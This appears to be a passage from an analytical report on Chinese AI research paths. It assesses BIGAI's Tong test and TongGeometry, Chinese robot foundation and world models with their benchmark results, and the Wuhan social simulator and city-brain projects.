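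The test of values is the most original part. The examiner gives the agent no instructions and watches what it does. In one example, a cup stands close to the edge of a table, and moving it to safety counts as evidence that the agent values safety. Question-and-answer benchmarks have no equivalent, since a question already tells the system what to do. But the result is ambiguous, because an agent might move the cup only because its programmers wrote a rule about cups, and an agent that cares about safety might fail to see the cup.

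The case for unlimited tasks is weaker. Peng and colleagues argue that if *N* tasks aren't enough to make a system general, then *N* + 1 aren't either. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. They also accept that in practice an examiner can use only a finite sample of tasks. A more serious problem is that if a system lacks one of the abilities, the platform fills the gap with a built-in model, so part of the score may be due to that model.

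Peng and colleagues describe the test without reporting any scores. BIGAI's published results for TongTong consist mainly of an age. Zhu's 2025 ICLR abstract put the agent at the level of a three- or four-year-old. By March 2026, according to 何, it had reached five or six, and BIGAI's brochure bases the same figure on a large number of comparative tests. The brochure doesn't list the tasks, give the scores or compare them with those of real children. A single age also doesn't show the six-number profile that the test is meant to produce, and it poorly describes an agent that can search the web but has trouble with a door handle.

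Zhu's abstract goes further and calls TongTong "self-conscious". Peng and colleagues suggest that a version of the mirror test, in which a child with a dot on its face touches the dot after seeing its reflection, could provide evidence of self-awareness. They don't report that TongTong has passed it.

Developers commonly write their own tests, and an institute can do so fairly if others can take the same test and check the marking. BIGAI's position is unusually circular because it developed the theory, based both the agent and the test on it, and then awarded the grade. Peng and colleagues also allow test scenes to be used for training, though each test uses new scenes. The grade isn't necessarily wrong, but outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

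Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, says in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that standard tests are worth having as "useful tools to play with", but not as definitive measuring devices. He doesn't think general intelligence is a precise quantity like temperature. On that view, the Tong test could still help show where an agent fails, a more modest purpose than certifying its age.

BIGAI already has most of what it would take to compare TongTong fairly with language models. In *TongSIM* (2025), its researchers turn multimodal language models into household agents through prompting alone. The models face eight types of task, including counting objects, solving puzzles, setting a table and packing luggage. They receive a written list of the objects with their names, colours and positions, which removes much of the need to interpret images. If outsiders chose new scenes and ran TongTong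 and current language models on the same tasks, the results would be much more informative than assigning TongTong a developmental age.

### TongGeometry

BIGAI's best-documented result comes from TongGeometry, a much narrower system that invents and solves geometry problems like those set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in January 2026, but the details here come from the 2024 preprint by Zhang, Song and colleagues, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*.

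The hard part of many geometry proofs is adding a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has equal base angles, one can join the midpoint of the base to the top. This splits the triangle into two smaller ones with three matching sides, so the base angles must be equal. The added midpoint is called an auxiliary construction. Olympiad problems may need several, and there are infinitely many points to choose from.

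TongGeometry first worked in the opposite direction to create its own training data. It started with a blank page and added points and lines step by step, and each choice opened a new branch of a search tree. At each step, a logic engine deduced every fact it could. The system then traced a fact back through its proof to find the points that the proof needed but the statement didn't. In the triangle example, it would save the equality of the angles as a problem and the midpoint as the hint.

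Statistics from 196 existing Olympiad problems guided this search toward interesting diagrams. It ran for 30 days on 10,368 processor cores and produced 6.7 billion problems, all of which require auxiliary constructions.

Zhang and colleagues used the data to fine-tune two language models. One suggests which construction to try next, and the other estimates how many steps remain, so that the search can concentrate on promising branches. AlphaGo chose its moves in a similar way. The second model is called a "value model", but it is unrelated to the V in CUV, which represents what an agent wants.

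| System | Past international Olympiads (30 problems) | Wider collection (225 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| TongGeometry, logic engine only | 18 | 101 |
| TongGeometry, without the value model | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry, complete | 30 | 183 |

The average gold medallist solves 25.9 of the first 30 problems. The main rival, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, also combines a language model with a logic engine. TongGeometry needed at most 38 minutes per problem on a computer with 32 processor cores and one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. AlphaGeometry needed 246 cores and four data-centre cards to finish within 90 minutes.

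The perfect score is impressive partly because AlphaGeometry's developers assembled those 30 problems. The wider collection is a less neutral test because Zhang and colleagues drew it from the same pool of Olympiad problems that had guided their search. They say, however, that none of the 225 was in the training data.

The comparison is also out of date. It omits AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, and it uses o1-preview, which is two years older than the OpenAI models that produced the mathematical results of 2026. The figure of a single graphics card also excludes the month of computing that produced the training data.

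TongGeometry can also write problems suitable for competitions. A gold medallist and a member of the Chinese national team helped its developers examine the candidates, and the developers submitted ten to two competitions. One became the only geometry problem in the 2024 Beijing round of a national school contest, and two were shortlisted for an American one. The paper's abstract describes all three as "selected". AlphaGeometry could solve three of the ten.

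TongGeometry still has trouble when a proof needs a long series of new points. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because their training data contain far fewer examples with many steps, the sort of weakness Zhu usually attributes to large models. The system also can't work on a problem until it has been translated into TongGeometry's formal language.

### Where the language models are

TongGeometry contains two language models. They are apparently based on DeepSeek-Coder, since Zhang and colleagues cite its paper when introducing them. The logic engine alone solves 18 of the 30 Olympiad problems, so the models account for the other 12. On the wider collection, the models account for 82 of the 183 solutions. TongGeometry is a good hybrid, but it doesn't show that BIGAI can do without the technology Zhu criticises.

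It doesn't fit the slogan either, since by Zhu's own classification it is closer to large data for a small task. The search for training problems drew on only 196 human examples but generated billions more to master plane geometry. The two language models had also learned from large amounts of human-written material before Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them.

It is less clear whether TongTong uses a language model. BIGAI's brochure mentions neural networks but doesn't identify the model that produces TongTong's speech, and neither 何 nor World Journal names one. The CUV scheme would allow a language model, because a skill in U can be any trained function. If TongTong uses one to talk, whether it counts as an alternative depends on what chooses the goals and checks the plans. BIGAI could settle this by publishing a diagram of the working system that names each model, along with tests of how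 TongTong performs without each one.

### Designed minds against scale

The main objection to Zhu's programme comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own ideas about thinking into machines. This helps for a while, but the resulting systems are then overtaken by search and learning, general methods that can use more and more computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, the field in which Zhu made his name. Zhu and his colleagues also criticise earlier cognitive architectures, writing that Soar, ACT-R and CLARION could handle only specific simple tasks and had trouble generalising. A follower of Sutton would expect CUV to have the same problems.

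BIGAI's first answer lies in CUV's design, which doesn't require programmers to write down how to recognise a cup or cook a meal. Neural networks can learn the skills, the parse graphs and the plans, while people supply only the overall arrangement. This makes CUV less vulnerable than the older systems, but it also raises the question of why a large enough network couldn't learn the arrangement too.

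Zhu's second answer is that scaling rests on a mistake. In his July 2026 speech, he called a language model a statistical tool for matching patterns in sequences of words. He said that marketing had turned three errors into investment stories: that large models are AGI, that AGI will emerge if they become large enough, and that AI could wipe out humanity. He added that more and more people admit that scale alone won't be enough. That may be true, but a method can work even if companies exaggerate what it can do, and Sutton's argument is about which methods have worked best in the past.

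The Caixin summary mentions David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and has raised $1.1 billion for a company that challenges language models. Silver is an awkward ally for BIGAI because he relies on reinforcement learning instead of human data, which Sutton would count as a general method.

Zhu's comparison with animals, whose inborn architecture limits what they can learn, is a better reply. But evolution found the human architecture by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years. The comparison is therefore better evidence that architecture matters than that Zhu's team can work out the right one by reasoning.

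TongGeometry is the best evidence for BIGAI's approach, because its well-designed structure beat a rival with more hardware. But geometry is an unusually favourable case, since its rules are complete and a logic engine can check every step with certainty. There is no comparable way to check whether TongTong was right to stop and talk to a stranger while looking for the cat's owner.

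## World models and embodied AI

TongTong's conversations are hard to check quickly, but when a robot reaches for a cup, anyone can see within seconds whether it succeeded. This quick feedback is a large part of the case for embodied AI.

The other part concerns data, since a body can encounter things that people never chose to record in text or pictures. The researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He, quoted by Hannas and colleagues, call the lack of physical interaction in large models "a bottleneck on the path to AGI". Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences considers embodied intelligence the only way for AI to keep developing. Hannas and colleagues add some advantages that are still theoretical. An agent that is continually corrected by sensor data should hallucinate less, and one that works among people could pick up social skills.

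Some researchers include embodiment in the definition of AGI. Wang Yequan of BAAI and Sun Aixin write that embodied AI is either an essential path to AGI or should be part of its definition. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from the premise that AGI requires agents that can act in the physical world. Under that definition, no chatbot could qualify, however capable. If AGI instead means matching people at most cognitive tasks, the claim becomes that a machine can't learn to think as people do without handling things. The human evidence for this is mixed. People who have been severely paralysed since birth can think as well as anyone, so skilled movement can't be necessary, but they still see, hear and ask others to move things for them.

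### From a camera image to a motor command

Most robot systems that Chinese laboratories publish are vision-language-action models. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines these as systems that take in camera images and a verbal instruction and produce the movement themselves, which excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a typical example, Ant Group's LingBot-VLA. Three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, photograph the table. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also handles images, processes the pictures together with an instruction such as "stack the bowls". A second network, the action expert, combines the result with the current positions of the robot's joints and outputs the next 50 movements as one chunk.

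The action expert can't simply output the average of what people did in similar situations. If half of them reached around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average would go straight into it. Instead it starts from random numbers and shifts them, a little at a time, toward one plausible movement. This is called flow matching. During training, the team mixes a recorded action *A* with random noise *ε*:

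mixture = *s* · *A* + (1 − *s*) · *ε*

Here *s* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded action), and the network learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the action. Suppose a person turned a joint by 10 degrees and the noise is −2. At *s* = 0.5, the mixture is 4 and the network should predict 10 − (−2) = 12. Moving from 4 at that rate for the remaining half gives 4 + 6 = 10, the recorded action.

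Alibaba's RynnBrain-VLA plans 32 steps at a time but starts on a new plan after every five, according to *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026). A robot that carried out the whole plan without checking its surroundings would miss anything that changed in the meantime.

### Trying an action before making it

A vision-language-action model learns mostly by imitation and needn't predict what its movements will cause. A world model does predict this. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and test their plans on it, as Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* recounts. The usual modern version, which *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) traces to a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber, is a network that learns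 the function

next state = *f*(present state, action)

The term has no agreed definition beyond that. Google calls Project Genie, which generates scenes that a user can walk through, a world model. The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model* reports that a team from Peking University, the video company Kuaishou and others wants to exclude text-to-video generators, because they neither perceive their surroundings nor interact with them. For a robot, the important input is the action, because a model that can't take the robot's own movement as an input can't predict what that movement will do.

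Picking up a mug shows how the parts could work together. RynnBrain describes a grasp as a point in the image, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000, and an angle. When Li and colleagues asked it to pick up a mug, it marked the handle. An answer of (620, 450) and 30 degrees would put the centre of the grip 62 per cent of the way across the image and 45 per cent of the way down, with the line between the gripper's fingers at 30 degrees. Another part of the system has to determine the depth, the direction of approach and how wide to open the gripper.

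Now suppose the mug is full and there is a glass next to it. A robot with a world model could use *f* to predict, step by step, the results of several grips before moving. Suppose it predicts that gripping the handle will tilt the mug by 10 degrees, gripping the rim will tilt it by 25, and closing the hand around the body will tilt it by only 2 but knock the glass. If the robot counts one point per degree of tilt and 50 points for touching the glass, the three grips score 10, 25 and 52, and it chooses the handle because that score is lowest. It then carries out the first few steps, takes new pictures and plans again. Without the penalty for the glass, it would have gripped the body and knocked the glass, so the scoring has to be right as well as the predicted physics.

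Replanning is necessary because prediction errors build up. If each predicted step has a 98 per cent chance of being close enough to reality, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a plan are close enough is only 36 per cent.

Several of the Chinese systems use prediction in a more limited way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, trained LingBot-VLA 2.0 to predict what the scene will look like at the end of each chunk of movements. This training is meant to make the network better at anticipating consequences, but the action expert still produces the movement directly, without comparing imagined alternatives.

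### Act, observe, retrain

The view of AGI that Qian finds among Chinese researchers and founders depends on a closed loop, in which the results of a robot's actions feed back into its training. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, calls these results "a reinforcement signal" that changes the model. Alibaba's Eddie Wu argues that fixed data, however vast, can't take AI beyond what people have already expressed. Researchers at Tsinghua have proposed a "self-evolving embodied AI" that would update its memory and goals as well as its model.

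American laboratories have in mind a loop in which an AI writes code for a better AI, runs it, checks the score and tries again. It can do this at the speed of its computers and in thousands of copies at once. A robot's loop runs at the speed of the physical world, because a faster chip doesn't make a mug fall any faster, and someone has to clean up if the mug breaks. The robot also needs a way to tell whether it succeeded, which is easy for a dropped mug and harder for a badly folded shirt. Using more robots helps, but each one has to be built or bought. A thousand robots practising a 30-second task for eight hours would make 960,000 attempts.

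Qian links this approach to China's chip shortage, but every round of retraining also needs chips, so the link holds only if experience is scarcer than chips. A laboratory could also run both loops.

So far the closed loop is largely a plan. LingBot-VLA and RynnBrain-VLA learned their tasks from human demonstrations. The Chinese startups Spirit AI and X Square are working on models that learn by trial and reward on real machines. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that robots in factories and warehouses are starting to supply data for the next round of training. But the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in 2025 that neither China nor the West had autonomous systems with continuously updated world models.

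Swarm intelligence would extend learning from one agent to many. Each agent does something fairly simple, and together they solve problems that none could solve alone. Zhang Yaqin has argued that a swarm of agents creates collective intelligence, and Hannas and colleagues note that networked robots could share what each has learned, so that all of them learn from one robot's mistake. As a separate path to AGI, this is the least developed of the ideas in the Five-Year Plan, because it covers how agents should combine but not how each should work. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI, an American company that builds language models, were a swarm by any reasonable definition.

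### What the laboratories have measured

The usual baseline in Chinese robot papers is π0.5, a 2025 model from the American startup Physical Intelligence. Anyone can download it and train it on their own tasks, which makes it convenient to test against.

| System | Test on real robots | Success | π0.5 on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA | 100 tasks, four types of robot | 16.9% | 13.0% |
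| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 9 tasks, AgileX robot | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 9 tasks, Galaxea robot | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| RynnBrain-VLA | 3 tasks, two types of robot | 86.7% | 65.0% |

The same American model succeeds from 9 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on who chose the tasks and the robot, so scores from different papers can't be compared.

The first LingBot-VLA test is the largest, with 22,500 trials across all models. It also included Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, which scored 7.3 per cent, and X Square's WALL-OSS, which scored 3.9 per cent. Ant was evaluating its competitors' models, but it trained every model on the same demonstrations and ran them on the same machines.

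LingBot-VLA 2.0's lead on the AgileX robot is much less secure. The success rates for single tasks are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten attempts at each. If so, the Chinese model succeeded in 31 of 90 attempts and the American one in 29. LingBot-VLA 2.0 fetched a keychain from a drawer every time with the AgileX robot but never with the Galaxea, so its success at this task did not carry over from one robot to the other.

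Alibaba's test had only three tasks, but it included a control. Li and colleagues built a second robot model from ordinary Qwen, which lacked RynnBrain's training on physical scenes, and put it through the same later stages of training. It succeeded 60 per cent of the time, against 86.7 per cent for RynnBrain-VLA. Training on space, contact and movement evidently helped the robot, at least on these tasks.

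BAAI has a similar result for Orca, which predicts the next state of a scene in an abstract form instead of generating pixels. The Decoder's *China's Orca world model matches specialized robotics systems* reports that Orca did as well as π0.5 on five tasks, such as stacking bowls and scooping sugar. The base model had never seen which movement goes with which image, so BAAI added a control module for the test and trained it on 200 recordings per task. Ordinary Qwen3.5 with the same control module did much worse, so learning to predict states seems to have helped. BAAI concedes that Orca is too small for full world modelling and has no sense of touch, force or sound.

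BAAI released Physis-v0.1 alongside Orca in June 2026 and called it the world's first general world foundation model, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster. The model is designed to obey physical laws, trace effects to actions, stay consistent over long periods and work in any field. These are the right goals for a world model, but the announcement included no scores to show that Physis meets them. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, claimed parity rather than a lead, telling reporters that China was no longer a follower in world models and stood at the same starting line as the rest of the world, as Taiwan's United Daily News reported.

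ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, calls world models one path to AGI and has invested heavily in them, according to Qian. Its *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model trained on web images, robot demonstrations and people's movements in virtual reality. ByteDance reports that the model outperformed π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

### Leaderboards

Shared benchmarks should be fairer than a company's own tests. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes one that lets outside teams run their models on a fleet of real robots over the internet. China Daily (2026) reported that Spirit AI's v1.5 took first place in January 2026, ahead of π0.5, with a 50.33 per cent success rate over 30 tasks. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 33.6 per cent for a deliberately simple model and 12.7 per cent for π0.5 on 11 of the benchmark's tasks.

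Spirit's next version then led RoboArena, which Nvidia developed with Stanford and Berkeley. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that it scored 1,924 to Nvidia's 1,881. If these scores work like chess ratings, Spirit's model would win about 56 per cent of its contests with Nvidia's. Even that lead is uncertain, because RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of models, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, on the robotics blog itcanthink, reports that some teams didn't finish the comparisons they had taken on. The organisers have since marked Spirit's score as based on few samples. The blogger, who once ran such a competition at Meta, concludes that there is no clear winner and that anyone could still come out ahead.

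Several Chinese universities launched WorldArena, a leaderboard for world models. In early June 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government announced in *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026) that a local model had "temporarily" come first at generating training data. At about the same time, The Next Web named a different Chinese company, DexForce, as the leader.

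The most surprising results come from RoboLab, NVIDIA's set of simulated tasks. The top two entries are "agentic" language models, which score 86.0 and 57.1 per cent, while π0.5 scores 28.0. *Harness VLA* (2026) shows one way such a system can work. An agent with a memory breaks the job into steps and calls on an unmodified LingBot-VLA to carry them out. The runner-up on RoboLab is SenseNova-RoboRSI. SenseNova is a brand of the Chinese company SenseTime, and RSI presumably stands for recursive self-improvement, a phrase that Chinese researchers are supposed to avoid.

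No entry on that list is named after Google's Gemini or Generalist, another American robotics startup, so it offers no direct comparison with either. Li and colleagues compare RynnBrain with Google's models on questions about images and video. The largest RynnBrain scores 75.0 on a test of spatial understanding, compared with 45.8 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On ERQA, Google's test of reasoning about robot scenes, RynnBrain scores 54.3, about the same as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and well below Gemini 3 Pro at 70.5.

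Together, these results put Chinese robot models among the best that are publicly available for testing. The results don't show how Chinese models compare with those that American companies keep private.

### Sixty thousand hours

Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no similar stock of robot movements existed, so companies have to make one. The main method is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot through a virtual-reality headset or a matching pair of arms while the robot records every image and joint position. Wu and colleagues gathered some 20,000 hours for the first LingBot-VLA. For version 2.0, Ant collected about 90,000 hours from 20 types of robot and discarded 40,000 of them for faults such as jerky movements and blurred video. It added 10,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands.

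The first LingBot-VLA's success rate kept rising as its training set grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. Similar steady improvement won investors over to language models. But version 2.0, with three times the data and a better design, gained only 4.4 points on the AgileX robot and nothing on the Galaxea.

LingBot-VLA 2.0 was trained on nearly three times the roughly 22,000 hours that a five-year-old child has been awake, yet it still fails most of the tasks in its own paper. The comparison is rough, since the child starts with an evolved brain and the robot's model builds on Qwen. Still, it suggests that having a body doesn't by itself make learning efficient, which weakens the hope that robots will deliver Zhu's "small data, big tasks".

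Simulation is much cheaper because a simulated robot never breaks and can practise all night. World models could also supply simulations. MoWorld 2.0, which the Chinese company 魔芯科技 released in November 2026, models wind, weight, heat and softness so that robots can practise in virtual rooms. According to ITHome's *魔芯科技发布基于华为昇腾原生的 4D 世界模型 MoWorld 2.0，场景可互动、编辑、调用*, the company trained it entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, so this line of work can proceed without Nvidia's.

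Skills learned in simulation often fail on a real robot, where friction varies, cables pull and cameras are slightly out of place. LingBot-VLA succeeds 87 to 89 per cent of the time in simulation and 17 per cent on real machines. Those figures come from different tasks, so much of the gap may be due to differences in task difficulty rather than lost skill. Nvidia says that models rank in much the same order in its simulation as on real robots, which would make simulators useful for choosing between models even if they overstate how well every model performs.

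Robots also perform worse on real-world tasks when conditions differ from their training. In one of Ant's tests, a robot had to collect fruit and a drink, carry them to a refrigerator and put them away. LingBot-VLA 2.0 succeeded in nine of 15 attempts when the objects and starting position matched its training, but in only two of 15 when the objects were unfamiliar and the starting position was up to 10 centimetres off. Under the same changes, π0.5 fell from seven successes to one.

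### Better robots or a path to AGI

Nearly all the systems described here contain a language model. LingBot-VLA started from Qwen2.5-VL, and RynnBrain 1.1 and Orca started from Qwen3.5. Xiaomi's robot model is also a vision-language model, according to *AIRIS* (2026), a benchmark paper. Orca and RynnBrain both did better on robots than Qwen did alone, but it is hard to call embodied AI an alternative to language models when it depends on them for its knowledge of everyday objects. BAAI says it eventually wants a world model trained from scratch on many kinds of signal, which would be a real alternative but doesn't exist yet.

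A robot that packed boxes perfectly could be very valuable commercially without bringing AGI any closer, because it might understand nothing else. A robot that could do an unfamiliar job without being shown how would be a better sign of general intelligence. LingBot-VLA, however, had 130 demonstrations of each task in its largest test, and Orca had 200. Wang Zhongyuan himself says that robots still generalise poorly to new scenes and tasks and can't reliably judge whether an object is fragile.

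If intelligence needs a body because physical experience supplies grounding that text lacks, a model with that experience should become better at thinking, not just at grasping objects. Laboratories could test this without a robot. Comparing RynnBrain with Qwen3.5 would come close to such a test, because RynnBrain is Qwen3.5 with additional training on physical scenes, though that training used mostly images and video rather than the model's own actions.

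Li and colleagues report that RynnBrain gets better at combining several views of a scene as model size increases, while Qwen gets worse, and they conclude that such reasoning requires embodied training. But the largest Qwen scores only 9.2 on MMSI, one of these tests. MMSI is multiple-choice, and guessing should give about 25, so Qwen's low score may be due more to the format than to the geometry. The extra training seems to have hurt performance on ERQA, where the largest Qwen3.5 scores 62.0, nearly eight points more than the RynnBrain model Alibaba made from it.

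## The Wuhan pilot and robots in use

Hannas and colleagues argue in their May 2025 report, *Wuhan's AI Development*, that one of China's alternative paths is already being tried outside the laboratory. They describe Wuhan, a large inland city and the capital of Hubei province, as a test bed where institutes from Beijing put AI into companies and daily life so that it can learn from the city and develop into AGI. They expect the government to repeat the scheme elsewhere if it succeeds. This is their most concrete case for a coordinated strategy.

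### Two branches from Beijing

Both halves of the programme are in Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone, known as Optics Valley. In May 2021 CASIA, Huawei and the zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI to local industry, science and commerce. CASIA's branch, Wuhan AI Research, opened that December and planned to hire 200 researchers. It helped develop Zidong Taichu, a model that handles several kinds of data and has a claimed 100 billion parameters.

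The Peking University–Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence (PKU-Wuhan) followed in November 2022. Zhu Songchun of BIGAI is its chief scientist, and Wu Zhiqiang, an electrical engineer who used to teach in Ohio, runs it. Its main project is a "large social simulator" (大型社会模拟器).

Only the simulator is clearly an alternative path. Hannas and colleagues distinguish Zidong Taichu from Western models because its research centre wants to build "evolvable" AI for "open and complex environments". That goal, stated on a website, is not evidence that the model keeps learning after training.

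The evidence that the two halves form one programme is also weak. Hannas and colleagues say the halves came together at an October 2024 forum, which PKU-Wuhan hosted and whose title mentioned both industry and social governance. A shared budget or data would be much better evidence. They also say that a January 2025 guide from China's main science foundation confirmed state backing for the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulated environments "driven by physical principles" but doesn't mention Wuhan or social governance. The state does back the simulator, since Peking University and the zone are both public bodies, but this is local and university support and doesn't reflect a national decision.

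### What the simulator is meant to do

The simulator is a virtual copy of Optics Valley. It uses de-identified data on 1.18 million people in an area of about 200 square miles, according to *Civilization in the making*, a September 2025 feature in *Science* that PKU-Wuhan reposted. The feature quotes only Zhu and a partner in the project. The simulator has three layers, with simulated citizens at the bottom, companies and schools in the middle, and government bodies at the top. Each agent has its own version of the C, U and V that BIGAI uses for TongTong.

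According to *Large Social Simulator*, a BIGAI developer's project page, the software uses records of people's movements to infer what they seem to value, such as speed, safety or convenience. Suppose a resident can walk to the metro in 8 minutes beside a busy road or in 11 minutes through a park, and nearly always chooses the park. The software could infer that avoiding the road is worth at least three minutes to this person. If the city planned to close the park, the software could then predict the resident's new route, and a million such predictions would show where crowds might form. But the prediction could be wrong if the resident chose the park for its trees and not to avoid traffic.

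Zhu says the simulator will let social scientists repeat experiments they can't carry out on a real society. Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, says it can show the long-term effects of different decisions. In November 2024, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* added internet security and the assessment of international policies to the list of uses. All these uses depend on how well the agents match real people, and running the simulation many times doesn't test that because every run uses the same assumptions.

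### How a model of a city would become AGI

According to Hannas and colleagues, the developers believe that AGI will emerge from data on the whole of human activity, without the falsehoods of the web. The AGI would then run the city better and learn from the results. Zhu's argument in *Science* is more about social skill. He says people are bound to one another by "invisible contracts", so an AI has to develop within a society to understand it.

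For the first idea to work, the city would have to act on the simulator's advice, record what happened and use the record to correct the agents. *Science* reports no such cycle. Without one, an AI in the virtual city learns how its simulated neighbours behave, including any errors the programmers built into them. That could still be useful practice for an agent like TongTong, as a flight simulator is for a pilot, but someone would have to check the virtual city against the real one.

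Wu says the simulator differs fundamentally from language models. Hannas and colleagues don't notice that their own evidence undercuts this claim. As a sign that Wuhan is the forerunner of a national effort, they cite a simulator built at Tsinghua, which Piao, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentSociety*. Its simulated people run on large language models. AgentSociety shows that the Wuhan simulator is spreading only if it belongs to the Wuhan programme, and in that case the programme relies on the technology it is supposed to replace.

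*Large-Scale Social Simulators* (2026), a Chinese review, describes the same move across the field, from hand-written rules to agents based on language models, but still calls their value for policy "potential". *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a much bigger simulation from two Beijing institutes, also built on language models. Even BIGAI's own training world, *TongSIM*, uses a mixture of rules and language models to control its background characters. Zhu, who usually compares language models to parrots, told a Beijing forum in March 2025 that large models are like the human subconscious, and that BIGAI wants to build the thinking and deciding parts on top of them.

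### What exists in Wuhan

PKU-Wuhan released version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024. By then, seven schools in the zone had used it for bullying alerts, fitness assessments and virtual-reality classrooms, according to Global Times' *AI social simulator released* (2024). Pilot projects in three residential communities included virtual-reality evacuation drills and efforts to stop people from throwing things out of high windows. None of these uses requires general intelligence, and they fall far short of "all aspects of daily life", to which Hannas and colleagues say the simulator extends AI's reach.

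The trials belong to a government-backed base for "intelligent social governance". China Daily's *OVC works with Peking University on intelligent social governance* reports a plan for 31 major tasks there by the end of 2027. In September 2025 a Peking University team visited the institute and one of the three communities, hoping to describe an "Optics Valley Model" that others could study. Peking University's *Professor Wang Dong’s Research Team Conducts Survey in Wuhan* (2025) lists the sites visited but gives no results. The simulator has also led to at least one finished product, a virtual-reality attraction in which visitors walk through the history of civilisation with AI companions.

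In 2026 the city's publicity focused on AI products and agents. In February Wuhan announced that it would create 225 AI products within three years, as GMT8 Press' *Wuhan initiates construction of a super large-scale AI city* (2026) reports. In June Optics Valley launched a plan to become a "city of agents" and said it already had 125 agent products on the market. Wu Zhiqiang told a reporter that the zone had the computing power, data and talent for an agent economy. The 证券时报 article that quotes him, *三年投入超10亿元 武汉光谷打造智能体之城*, does not mention the simulator his institute is building. Work on the simulator may well be continuing, but officials who saw it as the seed of AGI would have had good reason to mention it.

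CASIA's branch also works on a more practical kind of simulation. In November 2025 it opened a joint studio with Wuhan University to model river basins, combining weather, water flow and aquatic life, according to Wuhan University's *WHU and Wuhan AI Research launch AI-enhanced watershed simulator studio* (2025). Engineers can check a flood forecast against a river gauge within days, but no one can check a forecast of how a society will develop that quickly.

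Wuhan doesn't always carry out its plans on time. Hannas and colleagues cite a projection that the city's computing capacity would reach 30 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). In February 2026, Wuhan's target for 2028 was just over 15 exaflops. The two figures may cover different machines, but the difference is a reason not to treat a Chinese projection as an achievement.

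### The plan to spread it

Hannas and colleagues write of "plans for a nationwide rollout". Their clearest quotation is the slogan "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", but it comes from the website of CASIA's branch, which works on large models, while a different institute builds the simulator. They also cite a PKU-Wuhan brochure with a diagram that runs from communities to cities to "country and civilization". That looks very much like the three stages of research Zhu describes in *Science*, in which the team models first a neighbourhood, then a city, and eventually whole civilisations. Simulating a country does not require installing anything in it. As of September 2025 the simulator still covered one urban area.

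Their better argument is that China often tries things locally and then copies them elsewhere. They give two precedents from Wuhan, including service centres for new technology companies that began there in 1987. But two successes are weak evidence that pilots often spread, because the ones that stayed local are easy to forget.

In May 2026 another Peking University institute released a different kind of system for cities, UGGPT, an agent built on a large model that helps officials settle disputes and look up the law. Its developers tested it in Cao County, which has 1.7 million people, and say other cities can use it by adding local data, according to 环球网's *北京大学城市治理研究院发布城市治理大模型UGGPT* (2026). Peking University researchers don't seem to be waiting for the Wuhan simulator, even if Beijing has chosen it for the whole country.

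### City brains, ten years on

The simulator's closest predecessor is the "city brain" (城市大脑), software that gathers a city's data in one place and uses it to run services. Zhu says his simulator isn't a city brain, and the two do differ. A city brain reacts to what is happening now, while the simulator is supposed to predict what would happen if the city did something new. But both need the same kinds of data, and both are supposed to help officials manage traffic and public safety.

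Hangzhou and Alibaba built one of the first city brains in 2016 to reduce traffic jams. Cameras send pictures to Alibaba's cloud, which works out where traffic is congested and adjusts the traffic lights. Version 3.0 also uses GPS signals from vehicles, municipal records and data from public services. Stokols, in *China's Diverging AI Path*, calls the system successful but gives no figures for traffic before and after.

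Alibaba sold its city brain platform to other cities, and the national five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for "urban data brains". So Hannas and colleagues are right that an AI project can spread from one Chinese city to the whole country, but it can do so without its AI becoming more general.

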